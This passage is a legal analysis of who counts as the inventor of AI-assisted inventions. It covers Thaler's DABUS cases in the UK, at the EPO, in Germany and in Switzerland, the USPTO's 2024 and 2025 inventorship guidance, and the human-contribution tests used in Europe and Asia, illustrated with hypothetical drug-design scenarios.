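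A form without defects would probably not have saved the application. An applicant can file a divisional only while the parent is pending, and the judge held that the parent had lapsed automatically in June 2021, when the deadline for naming a valid inventor passed. Thaler did not file the divisional until May 2022. Without the parent's filing date, it would very likely have failed for lack of novelty, because the parent had already been published.

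#### The European Patent Office

The addendum Thaler filed in London was worded as part of "this European patent application". He had used the same text at the EPO, where it also failed. In *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (2026), decided on 5 February, an EPO board of appeal held that a designation must be clear and consistent because the right to the patent depends on it. Thaler pointed out that he had not ticked the box for additional inventors. The board answered that the addendum was part of the form and contradicted the rest of it.

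Thaler had also tried a softer addendum, which said he "had caused" DABUS to conceive of the invention. The board objected that conceiving an invention is what an inventor does, and that the text still credited DABUS with recognising the novelty, which the board called an inventor's core work. He then submitted, in German, the sentence that the German courts had accepted. The board refused that too, partly because of the form he used. The EPO form is for applicants who are not the inventor, or not the only one, so the added words left it unclear whether DABUS was a second inventor. The German form is also for sole inventors, and on it Thaler had expressly stated that the inventor was the applicant.

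In January 2026, three and a half weeks before the hearing, he filed a form with only his name on it. The board did not dispute that this might have solved the problem, but it refused to consider the form because he should have filed it earlier. The chairman of the examining division had twice invited him to make a new request at the November 2024 hearing, and he declined both times.

The EPO has therefore never ruled on the plain version of this claim. Just Patent Law (2026) notes that a further divisional application is already on file, so the question may return. Even then, the container might not get a patent, because the examiners objected that the application does not explain what a "fractal profile" is and that the shape has no technical effect compared with an earlier container.

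#### Germany

The German Federal Court of Justice's *DABUS* (2024) considered two versions that named Thaler. In one, the form gave his name and the description included a new sentence stating that an AI called DABUS had created the invention. The court rejected this version because a reader could not tell whether the sentence described a tool Thaler had used or denied that he was the inventor, and because the sentence was added when the rules allowed only limited changes to the description.

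In the other version, the form named Thaler as the inventor, followed by the words "which prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention" in the English translation. A lower court allowed this, and the head of the German patent office appealed, arguing among other things that forms must suit automatic processing. The Federal Court of Justice dismissed the appeal. It held that the added words showed clearly enough that Thaler was the inventor and DABUS the means, and that staff could easily disregard them when entering the data. The office could not check at that stage whether Thaler really was the inventor.

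Thaler objected that German law requires truthful statements and that he would be making a false one. The court disagreed, holding that an applicant can honestly name a human even if he thinks the AI made the main contribution, because some person will have contributed enough to count. It did not decide whether owning the system would be enough. Kim (2025), in *The Illusory Standard of Significant Human Contribution to AI-Assisted Inventions*, criticises the decision as a "surface-level approach" to inventorship. That description is fair, because the court accepted a form without deciding whether it was true, although it had been asked only about the form.

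#### Switzerland

The Swiss Federal Administrative Court (2025) examined the facts. Thaler asked it to accept DABUS as the inventor, failing that to accept the application without an inventor, and failing that to accept him as the inventor because he owned the software. The court rejected the first two requests. It granted the third but rejected his reason, because paying for the means of making an invention does not make anyone an inventor.

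After a public hearing in October 2024, the judges asked Thaler for more evidence of how DABUS had come to produce the invention. He maintained that he had given it no problem or task. The Swiss patent office called that technically impossible, but did not say what further human input DABUS would have needed. The court left the dispute unresolved and relied on what both sides accepted, which was that Thaler had helped to supply the data and train the system, and had passed its output to his patent attorneys. The judges concluded from this that he had recognised the output as a protectable invention, and that overall he had done enough to be the inventor. They ordered the office to continue examining the application in his name. Since this was only his third choice, they treated him as having won one-sixth of the case and ordered him to pay five-sixths of the costs.

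The inference that Thaler recognised the invention is weak. Sending the text to a lawyer shows that he thought it worth sending, but he had told the British office and the EPO that DABUS, not a person, had identified what was new. Both accounts could be true if DABUS flagged the idea first and Thaler then agreed. In that case, the Swiss court accepted Thaler's recognition even though it came after the machine's.

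### Do the rulings conflict?

The British, European and German decisions all rejected papers that put Thaler's name on the form but credited DABUS with the invention elsewhere. They found that the papers failed to state clearly that Thaler was the inventor, but none of them found that he was not.

The real mismatch is that Germany accepted a sentence that the EPO rejected. The difference between the forms only partly explains this. The EPO board said it might not have objected to Thaler's name alone on the same form, so the added words must have led to the rejection. The German judges thought those same words made DABUS's role clear. A sole inventor who applies in his own name can easily avoid the problem, because the EPO expects him to say so on the main request form and does not need the other one.

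Unlike the British and European tribunals, the Swiss court examined who the inventor was. It concluded that it was Thaler, which he had denied for years. As a result, he has an application under examination in Switzerland but none in Britain. A British or European tribunal that examined the evidence might or might not agree with the Swiss court.

The courts also started from different assumptions. The UK Supreme Court accepted, for the sake of argument, that no human had devised anything. The German court and the 2026 EPO board assumed that AI systems always need some human preparation or influence, so there will be someone to name as inventor. A reader commenting on IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) argues that the British judges should have reached the same conclusion by logic, because if a machine cannot be the inventor, then its creator, its operator or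 the person who interpreted its output must be. But ruling out the machine does not show that any particular person devised the invention. The German assumption is a claim about technology, and it will become harder to rely on as people contribute less to each result.

None of the four accepted that owning the machine is enough to claim a patent. Thaler relied on a 2021 remark by the EPO's Legal Board about owners and users naming themselves as inventors. He took it to mean that owning, using and training DABUS was enough. The 2026 board repeated the remark but declined to decide what kind of contribution makes someone an inventor. An owner may be free to name himself as inventor on the form without being entitled to the patent.

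### The applicant who says nothing

Thaler complained to the High Court that an applicant who did not mention the AI would have had no trouble. The judge agreed that this was "no doubt correct". The patent office's barrister had told the UK Supreme Court that if Thaler had named himself at the start, the office would have done nothing. The office does not ask whether a colleague was the real inventor, or even check the electoral roll to see whether the named person exists. The EPO and the German office do not verify the name either. The High Court judge suggested that a duty to identify AI-generated inventions might deserve consideration, but said this was not a matter for him.

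An applicant can get past the formalities by staying silent, but that doesn't make them an inventor. In Britain, others can rebut the presumption that the applicant is entitled to the patent. German law requires truthful statements to the patent office, whether or not anyone checks them. Thaler warned the Canadian office that naming a human who had not made the invention might count as an untrue material allegation, with serious consequences under the Patent Act. The office replied that this might be true but was not the issue before it.

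Someone who contributed to the invention and used AI as a tool has little reason to hide the AI's role. In Germany he can mention the system on the form, as long as the wording leaves him as the inventor. Someone who only owned the machine cannot do this truthfully, because an accurate account would show that he was relying on ownership alone.

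## The United States test for human inventorship

*Thaler v. Vidal* left open the question of inventions that people make with the help of AI. For these, American law relies on conception, a test that courts developed to determine which people had invented something. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has twice issued guidance on how to apply the test when some of the ideas came from a machine, withdrawing the first version when it issued the second.

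### What counts as conception

The standard account of the test comes from *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), a Federal Circuit case about the HIV drug AZT. In late 1984 the drug company Burroughs Wellcome found that AZT was active against two mouse viruses. By 6 February 1985 it had drafted a patent application that set out the compound's structure, the doses, and how to treat an HIV patient with it. The company had not itself tested AZT on HIV, but it had just sent a coded sample to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government research agency, where Samuel Broder's group had a test using the live virus. On 20 February Broder phoned to report that the compound worked.

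The generic drug makers Barr and Novopharm later argued that the NIH scientists were joint inventors, because the company had only a hope until that call. Barr had a government licence that it said would cover the NIH scientists' share.

The court rejected the argument for five of the company's six patents. It held that conception means having in mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea is definite when the inventor has a particular solution to the problem; a goal or research plan is not enough. Burroughs Wellcome's scientists started with the goal of treating AIDS, and they had a solution once they settled on AZT and knew how to give it to patients.

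The idea must also cover every feature of the claim and be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation. For a new chemical, the inventor must know its structure and a working way to make it. Because conception happens in the mind, courts want independent evidence of it, preferably a document from the time. The company's draft application provided that evidence. A log of prompts and answers could do the same for someone working with AI, though it could also show that the idea came from the machine.

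The inventors did not have to know, or even believe, that AZT would work. Finding that out is part of reduction to practice, the stage of making an invention work or describing it fully in a patent application. Broder's group used considerable skill, and very few other people could have interpreted the tests, but the group was confirming an idea that was already complete.

The sixth patent covered the use of AZT to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys. NIH scientists had first observed the rise in a patient study. The trial judge thought the company's scientists must have expected such an obvious effect, but the Federal Circuit sent the question back to the trial court. It focused on what the named inventors actually had in mind, not what a skilled person could have worked out. By the same logic, nobody has conceived a useful result in an AI system's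 output until someone notices it.

### The 2024 guidance

The office's first attempt, the USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), carried out an executive order by President Biden. It used the Pannu factors, which the Federal Circuit had set out in *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998) for deciding whether someone who worked with others is a joint inventor. That person must:

1. contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention;
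2. make a contribution whose quality is not insignificant beside the invention as a whole;
3. do more than explain well-known ideas or the state of the field to the real inventors.

Anyone who fails one of these factors is not a joint inventor. Despite the wording of the first factor, the USPTO stressed that reduction to practice alone is not enough.

The office newly applied these factors to one person working with an AI system and no other human. It reasoned that such a person must also contribute significantly to every claim in the patent. *USPTO Updates Guidance on Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, a note by the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes this as treating AI as an unnamed joint inventor. That seems right, because the second factor compares the person's contribution with the whole invention, including whatever the AI supplied.

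One of the USPTO's two worked examples concerned a transaxle for a model car, the part that combines the gearbox and the axle. Ruth and Morgan, engineers at a toy company, ask an AI system for an original design with a schematic and a description. *Inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions*, by USPTO officials Kim, Kumar and Sked (2024), covers the first three of the example's five scenarios. *When is the inventor of an AI model also an inventor* (2024), a post on the intellectual-property blog IPKat, covers all five.

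| What the people did | Inventors? | The office's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Morgan asked for a design, read it and agreed that it should work | No | They restated the problem and recognised the solution |
| Morgan built that design exactly, in steel | No | Building it is only reduction to practice, and steel is a common material for the purpose |
| They asked for alternatives, experimented with one and arrived at a different design, for which Morgan devised a clip | Yes | They supplied important features of the claimed design |
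| They asked the system what to make their own design from, and accepted a conventional material | Yes | They had already invented the transaxle |
| Maverick, an AI engineer, oversaw the building and training of the system | No | Maverick knew of no problem with transaxles |

The USPTO also allowed that a person might qualify as an inventor by writing a prompt that draws out a particular solution to a specific problem, or by building or training a system for that purpose. In the USPTO's second example, *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*, two researchers who built a model to overcome known defects in candidate drugs counted as inventors of a molecule the model produced.

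IPKat thought the line between building a system for a specific problem and building one for more general use could be fine, and expected ownership disputes over it. The developers of a general-purpose model would usually be in Maverick's position, since they had no particular gearbox or molecule in mind.

The same post predicted that almost any valuable AI-assisted invention would involve a significant human contribution, because the most capable systems were designed for specific problems and needed creative prompting. The prediction was reasonable in July 2024 but is harder to defend after OpenAI's mathematical results of autumn 2026.

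### The 2025 guidance

The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), published on 28 November, rescinded the earlier guidance in full. The office had announced the change two days earlier in *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025), saying it was implementing a January 2025 executive order that required agencies to review the previous administration's AI policies.

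The office now reasons that only people can be joint inventors. The Pannu factors therefore do not apply when one person works with an AI system, and the examiner asks whether that person conceived the invention under the ordinary test from the AZT case. When several people are involved, the examiner uses the Pannu factors to decide which of them are joint inventors, just as if nobody had used AI.

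The office compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. It says they may provide services and even generate ideas, but remain tools of "the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention". The office thus assumes that a human conceived the invention. That is in doubt in the first transaxle scenario, and the new notice contains no worked examples to settle it.

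Examiners also now have less reason to check whether the named inventors contributed significantly. In 2024 the patent office told them to reject a claim if the file or outside evidence showed that no named person had contributed significantly to it. The 2025 notice repeats the usual presumption that the named inventors are the true inventors, and it prescribes rejection only for applications that list an AI system or another non-human as an inventor.

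### Recognising a finished answer

Suppose Ruth, working alone, asks an AI system for a transaxle and receives a design she can build without changes. Under the 2024 guidance, she would not have been an inventor. The 2025 notice does not address her case, and there are reasonable arguments both for and against treating her as one.

On the generous reading, she conceived the transaxle when she read and understood the design. She then had a specific solution in mind, knew every feature of it and needed only ordinary skill to build it. In 2025 the USPTO similarly framed the question as whether the person had knowledge of everything in the claim. It also quoted the rule that inventors may "use the services, ideas, and aid of others", and cited *O'Reilly v. Morse* (1853) for the principle that an inventor may learn from books or conversations with experts.

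The AZT judgment also helps Ruth somewhat. In that case, the Federal Circuit held that an inventor's reasons for choosing an approach are irrelevant, quoting an earlier decision: "The important thing is that he did think in definite terms". So it may not matter that Ruth chose the design because a machine proposed it. Conception also requires somebody to recognise and appreciate the invention, and she was the first person to do so.

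The strict reading starts from the definition of conception as the *formation* of an idea in the inventor's mind. Ruth read the idea rather than forming it. The rule about other people's ideas does not clearly help her either, because the USPTO shortened it in 2025. The longer version, which the office quoted in 2024, allows an inventor to take such help "in the process of perfecting" the invention, which suggests that the inventor already has one. Morse had sought information and advice, which is much less than a finished telegraph. The 2024 guidance also cited *Solvay v. Honeywell* (2010), in which the Federal Circuit held that deriving someone else's invention and appreciating it was not conception. The guidance has since been rescinded, but that did not overrule the case.

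Ruth's best reply is that *Solvay* concerned an invention that somebody else had made, whereas her case has no other inventor. When courts refuse to credit a person who merely learned of an invention, it is usually because someone else has a better claim, and a machine has no claim.

Even so, the strict reading fits the older cases better. If understanding a finished design were enough to make someone its inventor, the first person to open the file would qualify, even though a colleague who opened it a minute later would have had the same idea. But a court might well prefer the generous reading if the invention were a valuable new drug and there were nobody else to credit.

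The 2025 guidance may also treat one user differently from two. If Ruth and Morgan read the design together, the Pannu factors apply between them, and each must have made a contribution that is not insignificant compared with the whole invention. Neither did, so both might fail to qualify, even though Ruth could be an inventor on the generous reading if she had read the design alone. The office may not have intended that result, but the notice gives no way to avoid it.

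The choice of reading also determines whether the new test is looser or stricter than the old one. Under the 2024 test, someone working alone with an AI needed only to contribute significantly to each claim. Now she must have conceived everything in the claim herself, because she has no joint inventor to share conception with. If features she took from the AI count as her conception, almost anyone who reads the output carefully will pass. If they don't, someone who devised half the features and accepted the rest from the AI would fail, though she would probably have passed in 2024. Such a harsh result is unlikely, because she would have had an invention of her own and used the AI's ideas to perfect it.

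Some practitioners still use the old wording. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the critical question as whether one or more people made a significant contribution to conception.

### When the idea is complete only after the experiment

In chemistry and biology, a person who starts from an AI system's suggestion may have another route to inventorship. Under the doctrine of simultaneous conception and reduction to practice, an inventor sometimes cannot show a complete idea until an experiment succeeds. The Federal Circuit traced the doctrine to *Smith v. Bousquet* (1940), a dispute over who first invented the use of two known compounds as insecticides. Before the successful tests, neither side knew which insects the compounds might kill or how to apply them, so neither had a definite idea of the invention. In *Amgen v. Chugai*, a later case about a gene, the court found no conception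 until the scientists had isolated the gene, partly because others had tried the suggested strategy and failed.

Suppose a model lists 200 molecules that might block a protein. A chemist cannot make some of them by the suggested methods, and most of the others do nothing, but after months of changes she has one that works. She can argue that she conceived the final molecule in the laboratory, because nobody had a definite idea of it until then. The USPTO accepted in 2024 that a successful experiment on an AI system's output could sometimes be a significant contribution.

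The office cited *Dana-Farber v. Ono* (2020), a dispute over a cancer treatment, as an example. A scientist named Freeman had used an automated search tool to identify 292 matching biological sequences, then run experiments to find which types of tumour carried a particular protein. The court held that this work was enough to make him a joint inventor. Using software for the search did not count against him, but his contribution went well beyond reporting its results.

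The AZT case limits how far the doctrine can go. Barr and Novopharm argued that in an experimental field nobody has conceived an invention without good reason to expect it to work, and the Federal Circuit rejected that argument. The idea itself must have been incomplete, as when later failures show that the inventor was still searching; an unpredictable field is not enough. If a model supplies one exact structure and a working way to make it, and a short test confirms the prediction, the chemist resembles Broder's group at NIH, whose skilled and necessary work did not by itself make them inventors. She would then have to rely on the generous reading to qualify as an inventor. As models become more accurate, running the experiment will be less likely to make a person an inventor.

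The wording of a claim may help a chemist qualify as an inventor. In *Hitzeman v. Rutter* (2001), the claims specified the size of particles that altered yeast would produce, and a scientist who merely hoped for such particles had not conceived them. A chemist who discovers an unexpected property in the laboratory might therefore be the first to conceive an invention whose claim includes that property, even if an AI model supplied the molecule. The T-cell patent in the AZT case raised a similar possibility. Judge Lourie dissented on that patent because he thought the rise in T-cells was an inevitable result of the treatment. He compared the majority's approach to treating pain relief as a separate invention from giving aspirin to someone in pain.

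He also rejected the idea that later experiments affect whether a conception was complete. In his view, the idea was already conceived before testing, whether or not it then worked. If courts adopted that position, laboratory work would establish human inventorship for fewer AI-assisted patents.

### The guidance and the courts

Courts are free to disagree with the USPTO on these points. The office stated in 2024 that its guidance did not have "the force and effect of law" and only set out how it interpreted the statute and the case law. The 2025 notice has no such disclaimer, but it is also guidance for examiners and cannot change the Patent Act or bind a judge. A court that took the strict reading could still invalidate a patent that the office granted without asking about AI.

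As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether a person who recognises an AI system's finished solution has conceived it, and the office does not appear to have issued anything further on the point. Lawyers have applied the 2026 ruling in *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* to AI-assisted patents, though the case did not involve AI. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That* (2026) treats the ruling as a warning that a patent with the wrong inventors is invalid unless the owner can correct the error.

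### Designs, plants and foreign applications

The 2025 guidance also covers design patents, which protect the ornamental appearance of a product. The Federal Circuit applies the same inventorship standard to them as to ordinary patents. An image generator can produce a complete appearance from a short request, so a designer who only picks an image is in Ruth's position.

Plant patents cover new varieties that the inventor has reproduced asexually, for example from cuttings. The statute gives them to whoever "invents or discovers" such a variety, but in *In re Beineke* (2012) the Federal Circuit held that the inventor must have helped to create the plant as well as recognising that it was unique. The USPTO applies that rule to varieties that people develop with AI. The rule comes from a separate part of the statute, so it does not settle whether recognition alone is enough for molecules and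 machines, but it gives some support to the strict reading.

An applicant who has filed abroad can often claim priority in the United States, which gives the American application the benefit of the earlier foreign date. Under a rule the office kept almost unchanged from 2024, both applications must name the same inventor or have at least one joint inventor in common, and that inventor must be a natural person. The office will therefore refuse a priority claim based on a foreign application that names only an AI system, such as Thaler's South African application. Adding a person's name only to the American application would not fix this, because the foreign application must name the same person.

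Without priority, anything published between the two filings may count against the American application. If the foreign application names a person and an AI system as joint inventors, the applicant can keep the priority date by listing only the person in the United States. An international application that names both can enter the American system the same way.

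## Tests for human contribution in Europe and Asia

Inventorship in American law depends on conception, meaning the idea a person formed in her mind. Courts in Europe and Asia more often consider what she added to the result, and some may accept contributions that would be hard to count as conception. None of these courts appears to have decided a dispute between people over an invention made with a modern AI model, so the tests come from older cases about human colleagues and from the DABUS rulings.

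### Germany

In its 2024 DABUS decision, the German Federal Court of Justice held that a person who used AI is an inventor if her contribution significantly influenced the overall success. Germany's official English summary, in WIPO's *Contribution of Germany to a Document updating Sections V and VI*, uses the phrase "substantially influenced". The court took the test from its own case law on joint inventors, citing a 2020 judgment about a heart-valve prosthesis. A joint inventor's contribution must be creative, but it need not be inventive by itself, and judges should not examine the claim feature by feature to see which parts were already known. They disregard only contributions that made no real difference to the solution and those that someone made on another person's instructions.

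Among human colleagues, this rule decides who shares the credit for an invention they made entirely between them. The court applied it unchanged to a person working only with a machine, so she might qualify by contributing a small share even though no human contributed the rest. The USPTO took a similar approach in 2024, when it borrowed the Pannu factors, but abandoned it the next year. The usual German description of an inventor is more demanding. According to WIPO, an inventor must work out how to solve a specific technical problem by specific technical means, and supplying money or facilities is not enough.

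The court did not say how much influence is significant. It listed activities that scholars disagree about: making, owning or possessing the system, programming or training it specially, starting the search that found the invention, and checking and choosing among several results. It declined to decide whether any of these is enough, and assumed only that somebody would always qualify as an inventor.

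Some summaries make the German test sound looser than it is. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Germany*, a law-firm note, says the human influence need not be "inventive or substantial". It is roughly right that the influence need not be inventive, but saying it need not be substantial contradicts the court's wording. The EPO Boards of Appeal reported that the German ruling treated the type or intensity of the contribution as not decisive. The German judges meant that they could decide Thaler's appeal without settling what type or intensity was required.

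### Switzerland

In its press release on the Swiss case, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), the Federal Administrative Court gives a three-part test. The person must contribute substantially to the AI's processing of data, recognise the outcome as a patentable invention, and apply for protection.

The Swiss Federal Administrative Court identified four points at which people usually take part: supplying data, training the system, using it, and recognising what it has produced. Scholars disagree about which of these makes someone an inventor. Some choose the person who combined the data sets and designed the experiments behind them, others the user who set the system its task, and most the person who recognises the output as a patentable invention. The court found the majority view understandable because patentability depends on the result rather than how it was reached, and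 accidental discoveries can be patented. But it left the threshold largely open, adding only that someone who made several relevant contributions is likely to qualify.

Applying for protection can hardly be a real condition, since the applicant is often the inventor's employer. The judges used Thaler's application only as evidence that he had recognised an invention, but the press release seems to present it as a requirement.

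Recognising patentability is an awkward test too, because patentability is a legal question. The first person to recognise it might be the patent attorney, and nobody thinks the attorney is the inventor. A better test is whether the person recognised the output as a technical solution, which is what *AI cannot be an inventor*, a note by Swiss lawyers (Züst, Ling and colleagues, 2025), describes Thaler as having done. Even with this change, the majority view is generous, since it would make Ruth an inventor when she only read a finished transaxle design and agreed that it should work.

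### The European Patent Office

The EPO board that rejected Thaler's forms in February 2026 used the broadest wording of all. It said that it should be possible in principle to identify people to whom "a causal contribution to the invention is attributable". Part of its reasoning was that the Convention's rules on patentability do not exclude AI-generated inventions, yet nobody could patent them if no human could count as their inventor.

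Causing an invention is a much lower bar than devising it, since even the person who bought the computers is a cause of whatever they produce. The board presumably did not mean to include her. Its remark that recognising what is new and important is an inventor's core work points towards the Swiss majority view. But the board expressly left open what kind of human contribution is enough, as CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent Office* also notes. It gave its decision the lowest of the EPO's four circulation grades, so it probably did not intend to set a general test.

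The EPO's examination guidelines require the inventor to be a natural person, but the office does not check that the person named is the actual inventor, so it may never need a threshold for human contribution. National courts will have to set one, and national laws differ. In France, the inventor is the person who finds the means of achieving a result, and stating a problem or a goal is not inventing. Finland, by contrast, told WIPO that when AI is used as a tool, the inventor could be the person who operates the system, designs the algorithm or collects the data.

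### Britain and Australia

In British law, the "actual deviser" is the person who "came up with the inventive concept", in the words of the House of Lords in *Yeda v Rhône-Poulenc Rorer* (2007). The Court of Appeal had earlier held that a court should identify the inventive concept and then determine who devised it. Contributing to a claim is not enough unless the contribution was part of that concept.

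*Yeda* concerned a cancer treatment that combined certain antibodies with an existing type of drug because the two worked better together. A scientist on one side had supplied the antibodies, and scientists on the other had devised and carried out the work with them. The Lords suggested that supplying the antibodies amounted to no more than supplying common general knowledge. When an invention is a combination of known things, the inventor is whoever put them together. If an AI model had proposed the combination, the scientists who tested it would have had a much weaker claim to be the inventors.

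The inventive concept can be hard to identify because inventors often do not know exactly what separates the claimed invention from the prior art. A bare proposal is not enough to make someone the deviser. In a remark that was not part of his decision, Lord Justice Jacob described the deviser as someone who turned what was "airy-fairy" into something practical. That description helps people who make an AI system's vague suggestions work, but not those who receive a complete design. In 2025, the High Court left open whether training or prompting a system could be enough.

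Australian courts use a similar test. An inventor must contribute materially to the inventive concept, which judges identify from the whole specification, including the claims. One invention can contain several inventive concepts, each from a different person.

### China, Japan, Korea and India

Chinese regulations define an inventor as a person who makes creative contributions to the "substantive features" of the invention. Courts connect creative contributions with innovative intellectual work on those features. Someone who only provides a laboratory or organises the project does not qualify. The Chinese patent office's examination guidelines forbid applicants to name an AI system as an inventor, and an examiner who finds one on the form will ask for a correction.

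Japan has no statutory definition of an inventor, so its courts start from the definition of an invention as a creation of a technical idea that uses the laws of nature. They identify the distinctive part of the invention, which is absent from the prior art and solves the problem particular to the invention, and then ask who contributed to creating it. The Japanese Supreme Court held in 1977 that an invention is complete once the idea is concrete enough for a skilled person to carry it out repeatedly, and contributions after that point do not count toward inventorship. Funding, general supervision and routine work do not count either.

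Japan's patent office has no guidance on how this test applies to people who use AI. For the office's study of how to protect AI inventions, *AI発明の保護に関する調査研究報告書* (2026), Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting interviewed 11 companies and research bodies. Eight saw no need to change the test. Those who wanted a change thought that people who give an AI a new problem, or evaluate what it invents, should be able to qualify as inventors. Many interviewees wanted official guidance but worried that a strict version would leave them with nobody to name as an inventor. The researchers also consulted five legal experts, who broadly thought that the existing test was flexible enough. Some expected it to produce different results for a person working with AI than for two people working together. One reason they gave for not hurrying was that the USPTO had just withdrawn its own detailed guidance.

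South Korea has gone furthest. On 8 June 2026 its patent office announced a guide for applicants, which the journalist 이 (2026) describes in *AI patent applications require meaningful human creative contribution*. Under the guide, a person must have made a substantive contribution to the creative process. Typing general instructions into an AI system and filing the output does not qualify, and a patent granted on that basis would be invalid. An examiner who doubts there is a legitimate inventor can raise an objection and ask for evidence such as a research notebook. The guide does not specify how specific the instructions must be, or how much the person must change the output.

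India's Patents Act defines the "true and first inventor" mainly by exclusion. It excludes the first person to import an invention into India and anyone who first received it from abroad. Read literally, the second exclusion might cover a chemist in Mumbai whose model runs on a server in Oregon, though the drafters surely did not intend that. The patent office's 2026 DABUS ruling requires the inventor to be a natural person, and *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (Singh, Sareen and Joshi, 2026) gives that as the current position. Neither the ruling nor the Act specifies how much a person must contribute to qualify.

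All seven offices in the table insist on a human inventor. "None apparent" means that the office seems to have said only that.

| Office | General test for people | Threshold for people who use AI |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | No definition in the Convention | None; a board mentioned a causal contribution but did not define it |
| United Kingdom | Devised the inventive concept | None apparent |
| Australia | Contributed materially to the inventive concept | None apparent |
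| China | Contributed creatively to the substantive features | None apparent beyond the general test |
| Japan | Helped to create the distinctive part | None |
| South Korea | Contributed substantively to the creative process | General instructions and unaltered output are not enough |
| India | "True and first inventor", otherwise undefined | None apparent |

### One drug molecule, three ways of using the model

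Suppose a chemist wants to patent a new molecule. She used a model that another company built and trained, and there are three versions of what she did.

- Target only: she named the protein that drives the disease, then made the first molecule the model proposed, using a standard method.
- Limits and selection: she restricted the size and structure of the molecules, received 200 candidates, tested them in assays (laboratory measurements of their activity) and chose the best.
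- Alteration: she took the model's best candidate and replaced a group of atoms that the liver would have destroyed. The model had not suggested the change, and the drug would not work without it.

No court has ruled on facts like these. In the table, "settled" means the answer follows directly from an existing rule, and "inference" means the answer requires a guess about how a court would extend a rule.

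| Test | Target only | Limits and selection | Alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably not (inference) | Arguable (inference) | Very probably (inference) |
| Germany | Arguable (inference) | Probably (inference) | Yes (settled) |
| Switzerland | Arguable (inference) | Probably (inference) | Yes (settled) |
| EPO: will it accept her name? | Yes (settled) | Yes (settled) | Yes (settled) |
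| EPO: did she make a causal contribution? | Probably (inference) | Probably (inference) | Yes (settled) |
| United Kingdom | Probably not (inference) | Arguable (inference) | Yes (settled) |

#### Target only

In the United States, the chemist is in Ruth's position and would need a court to accept that understanding a finished answer amounts to conception. Her position in Britain is no better, because the inventive concept lies in the molecule, which she did not devise. The model gave her an exact structure, so she had no vague idea to make practical.

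She has a better chance under German law, since the Federal Court of Justice left open whether activities such as starting the search are enough. The people who built the model might also claim to have influenced the result. In Switzerland her case is weaker than that of Thaler, who had supplied data and trained his system, but she used the model and recognised the answer, which is enough for most scholars. The EPO would simply accept her name unless something else in the papers credited the model as the inventor.

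She would probably fail the test in the Korean guide, unless naming a particular protein is more than a general instruction. She would probably fail in Japan too, because the molecule's design was complete before she made it.

Kim and Block (2026), in *The Hidden Trap in AI Innovation*, take the example further. They imagine a laboratory that proposes experiments, runs them with robots so that nobody even has to carry out the tests, reads the results and repeats the cycle until it finds a mutation that makes an enzyme twenty times more active. The two American writers argue that the patent system has nothing to reward if the human contribution has no link to the conception of what the patent claims. A German court might still look for whoever started the laboratory running.

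#### Limits and selection

In the United States, the chemist's case depends on whether her assays completed the idea or only confirmed structures the model had already worked out. A law-firm note, Mondaq's *USPTO issues superseding guidance on inventorship for AI-assisted inventions*, suggests a team member who interprets ambiguous AI results and decides what to pursue may now qualify. No court has adopted this reading of the 2025 guidance.

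She could improve her chances in the United States by claiming a class of molecules defined by the structural limits she set. This would help less in Britain, where contributing to the wording of a claim counts only if it also contributes to the inventive concept. She devised at least part of that concept if her limits were the reason the drug worked. If they were rules of thumb that any medicinal chemist would have applied, she can rely only on the selection.

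The German court did not decide whether selecting among results is enough by itself. But limits, assays and selection together look like both a significant influence on the outcome and the "several relevant contributions" that the Swiss judges meant.

#### Alteration

The chemist devised a feature that the drug needs and that nobody had suggested to her, so she is an inventor under the ordinary German, Swiss and British rules. In the United States, there is a small doubt about whether she also conceived the parts she took from the model.

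This answer depends on her change being important. If she had only converted the molecule into a common salt form to make it dissolve, the inventive concept in Britain and the distinctive part in Japan would both lie in the structure the model originally produced. Her case would then be little stronger than if she had named only the target.

### Is the German threshold real?

Patent scholar Daria Kim, writing in the journal *IIC* in 2025, calls the German standard illusory. She accepts that the court kept the principle that a person must contribute enough to count as an inventor. But it then accepted Thaler's form, even though his own statement there about the machine gave reason to doubt that he was the inventor. She sums up the court's approach as "any human would do" and expects trivial involvement to pass, especially where nobody is likely to contest it. The inventor's name would then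 become a legal fiction. In her reading, the court cared more about keeping AI-assisted inventions patentable than about whether anyone deserved the credit.

One defence of the decision is that the court was dealing only with a form and had no reason to apply the test to Thaler's work. In a dispute over who invented something, a court would have to apply it, and a person whose contribution made no difference would lose. *A different perspective on AI inventors and Germany's DABUS decision "paradox"* (2025), an article in the *European Intellectual Property Review*, also argues that the court did not contradict itself by refusing DABUS and accepting Thaler. It draws on the British and Australian appeals and on the wider aims of the patent system.

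Kim's criticism of the court's assumption that some human will always qualify as an inventor is harder to answer. If a test must always produce an inventor, courts can use it to help choose between people but not to find that an invention had no human inventor. As models do more of the work, courts will have to treat smaller and smaller human contributions as significant.

There are still good arguments for a low threshold. Patent law has never required inventors to work hard or to be clever in any way that an examiner could measure. A chemist who notices a useful result in a contaminated flask can patent it, even though the result came from luck. It is hard to see why someone who chooses a model's answer well should be treated differently.

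Development cost is another argument for a low threshold of human contribution. Drug companies told the Japanese researchers that even a compound designed entirely by AI would need enormous investment and many experiments before it became a medicine, and that without a patent they could be unable to recover the money. This is a reason to protect the drug rather than to call the chemist its inventor, but as long as patents require a human inventor, a low threshold gives companies that protection without new legislation.

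A low threshold also lets the chemist describe her work accurately and keep her patent. Where officials rarely check, applicants mostly fail a strict test only if they admit how much the AI did.

These arguments are persuasive for the chemist who tested 200 candidates, but less so for the one who typed in the name of a protein. Among human colleagues, a loose test is unfair to the real inventor, who can object. When the other contributor is a machine, a loose test harms the public, which has to respect a patent that somebody obtained with very little effort. The inventive-step requirement then becomes the main protection against such patents.

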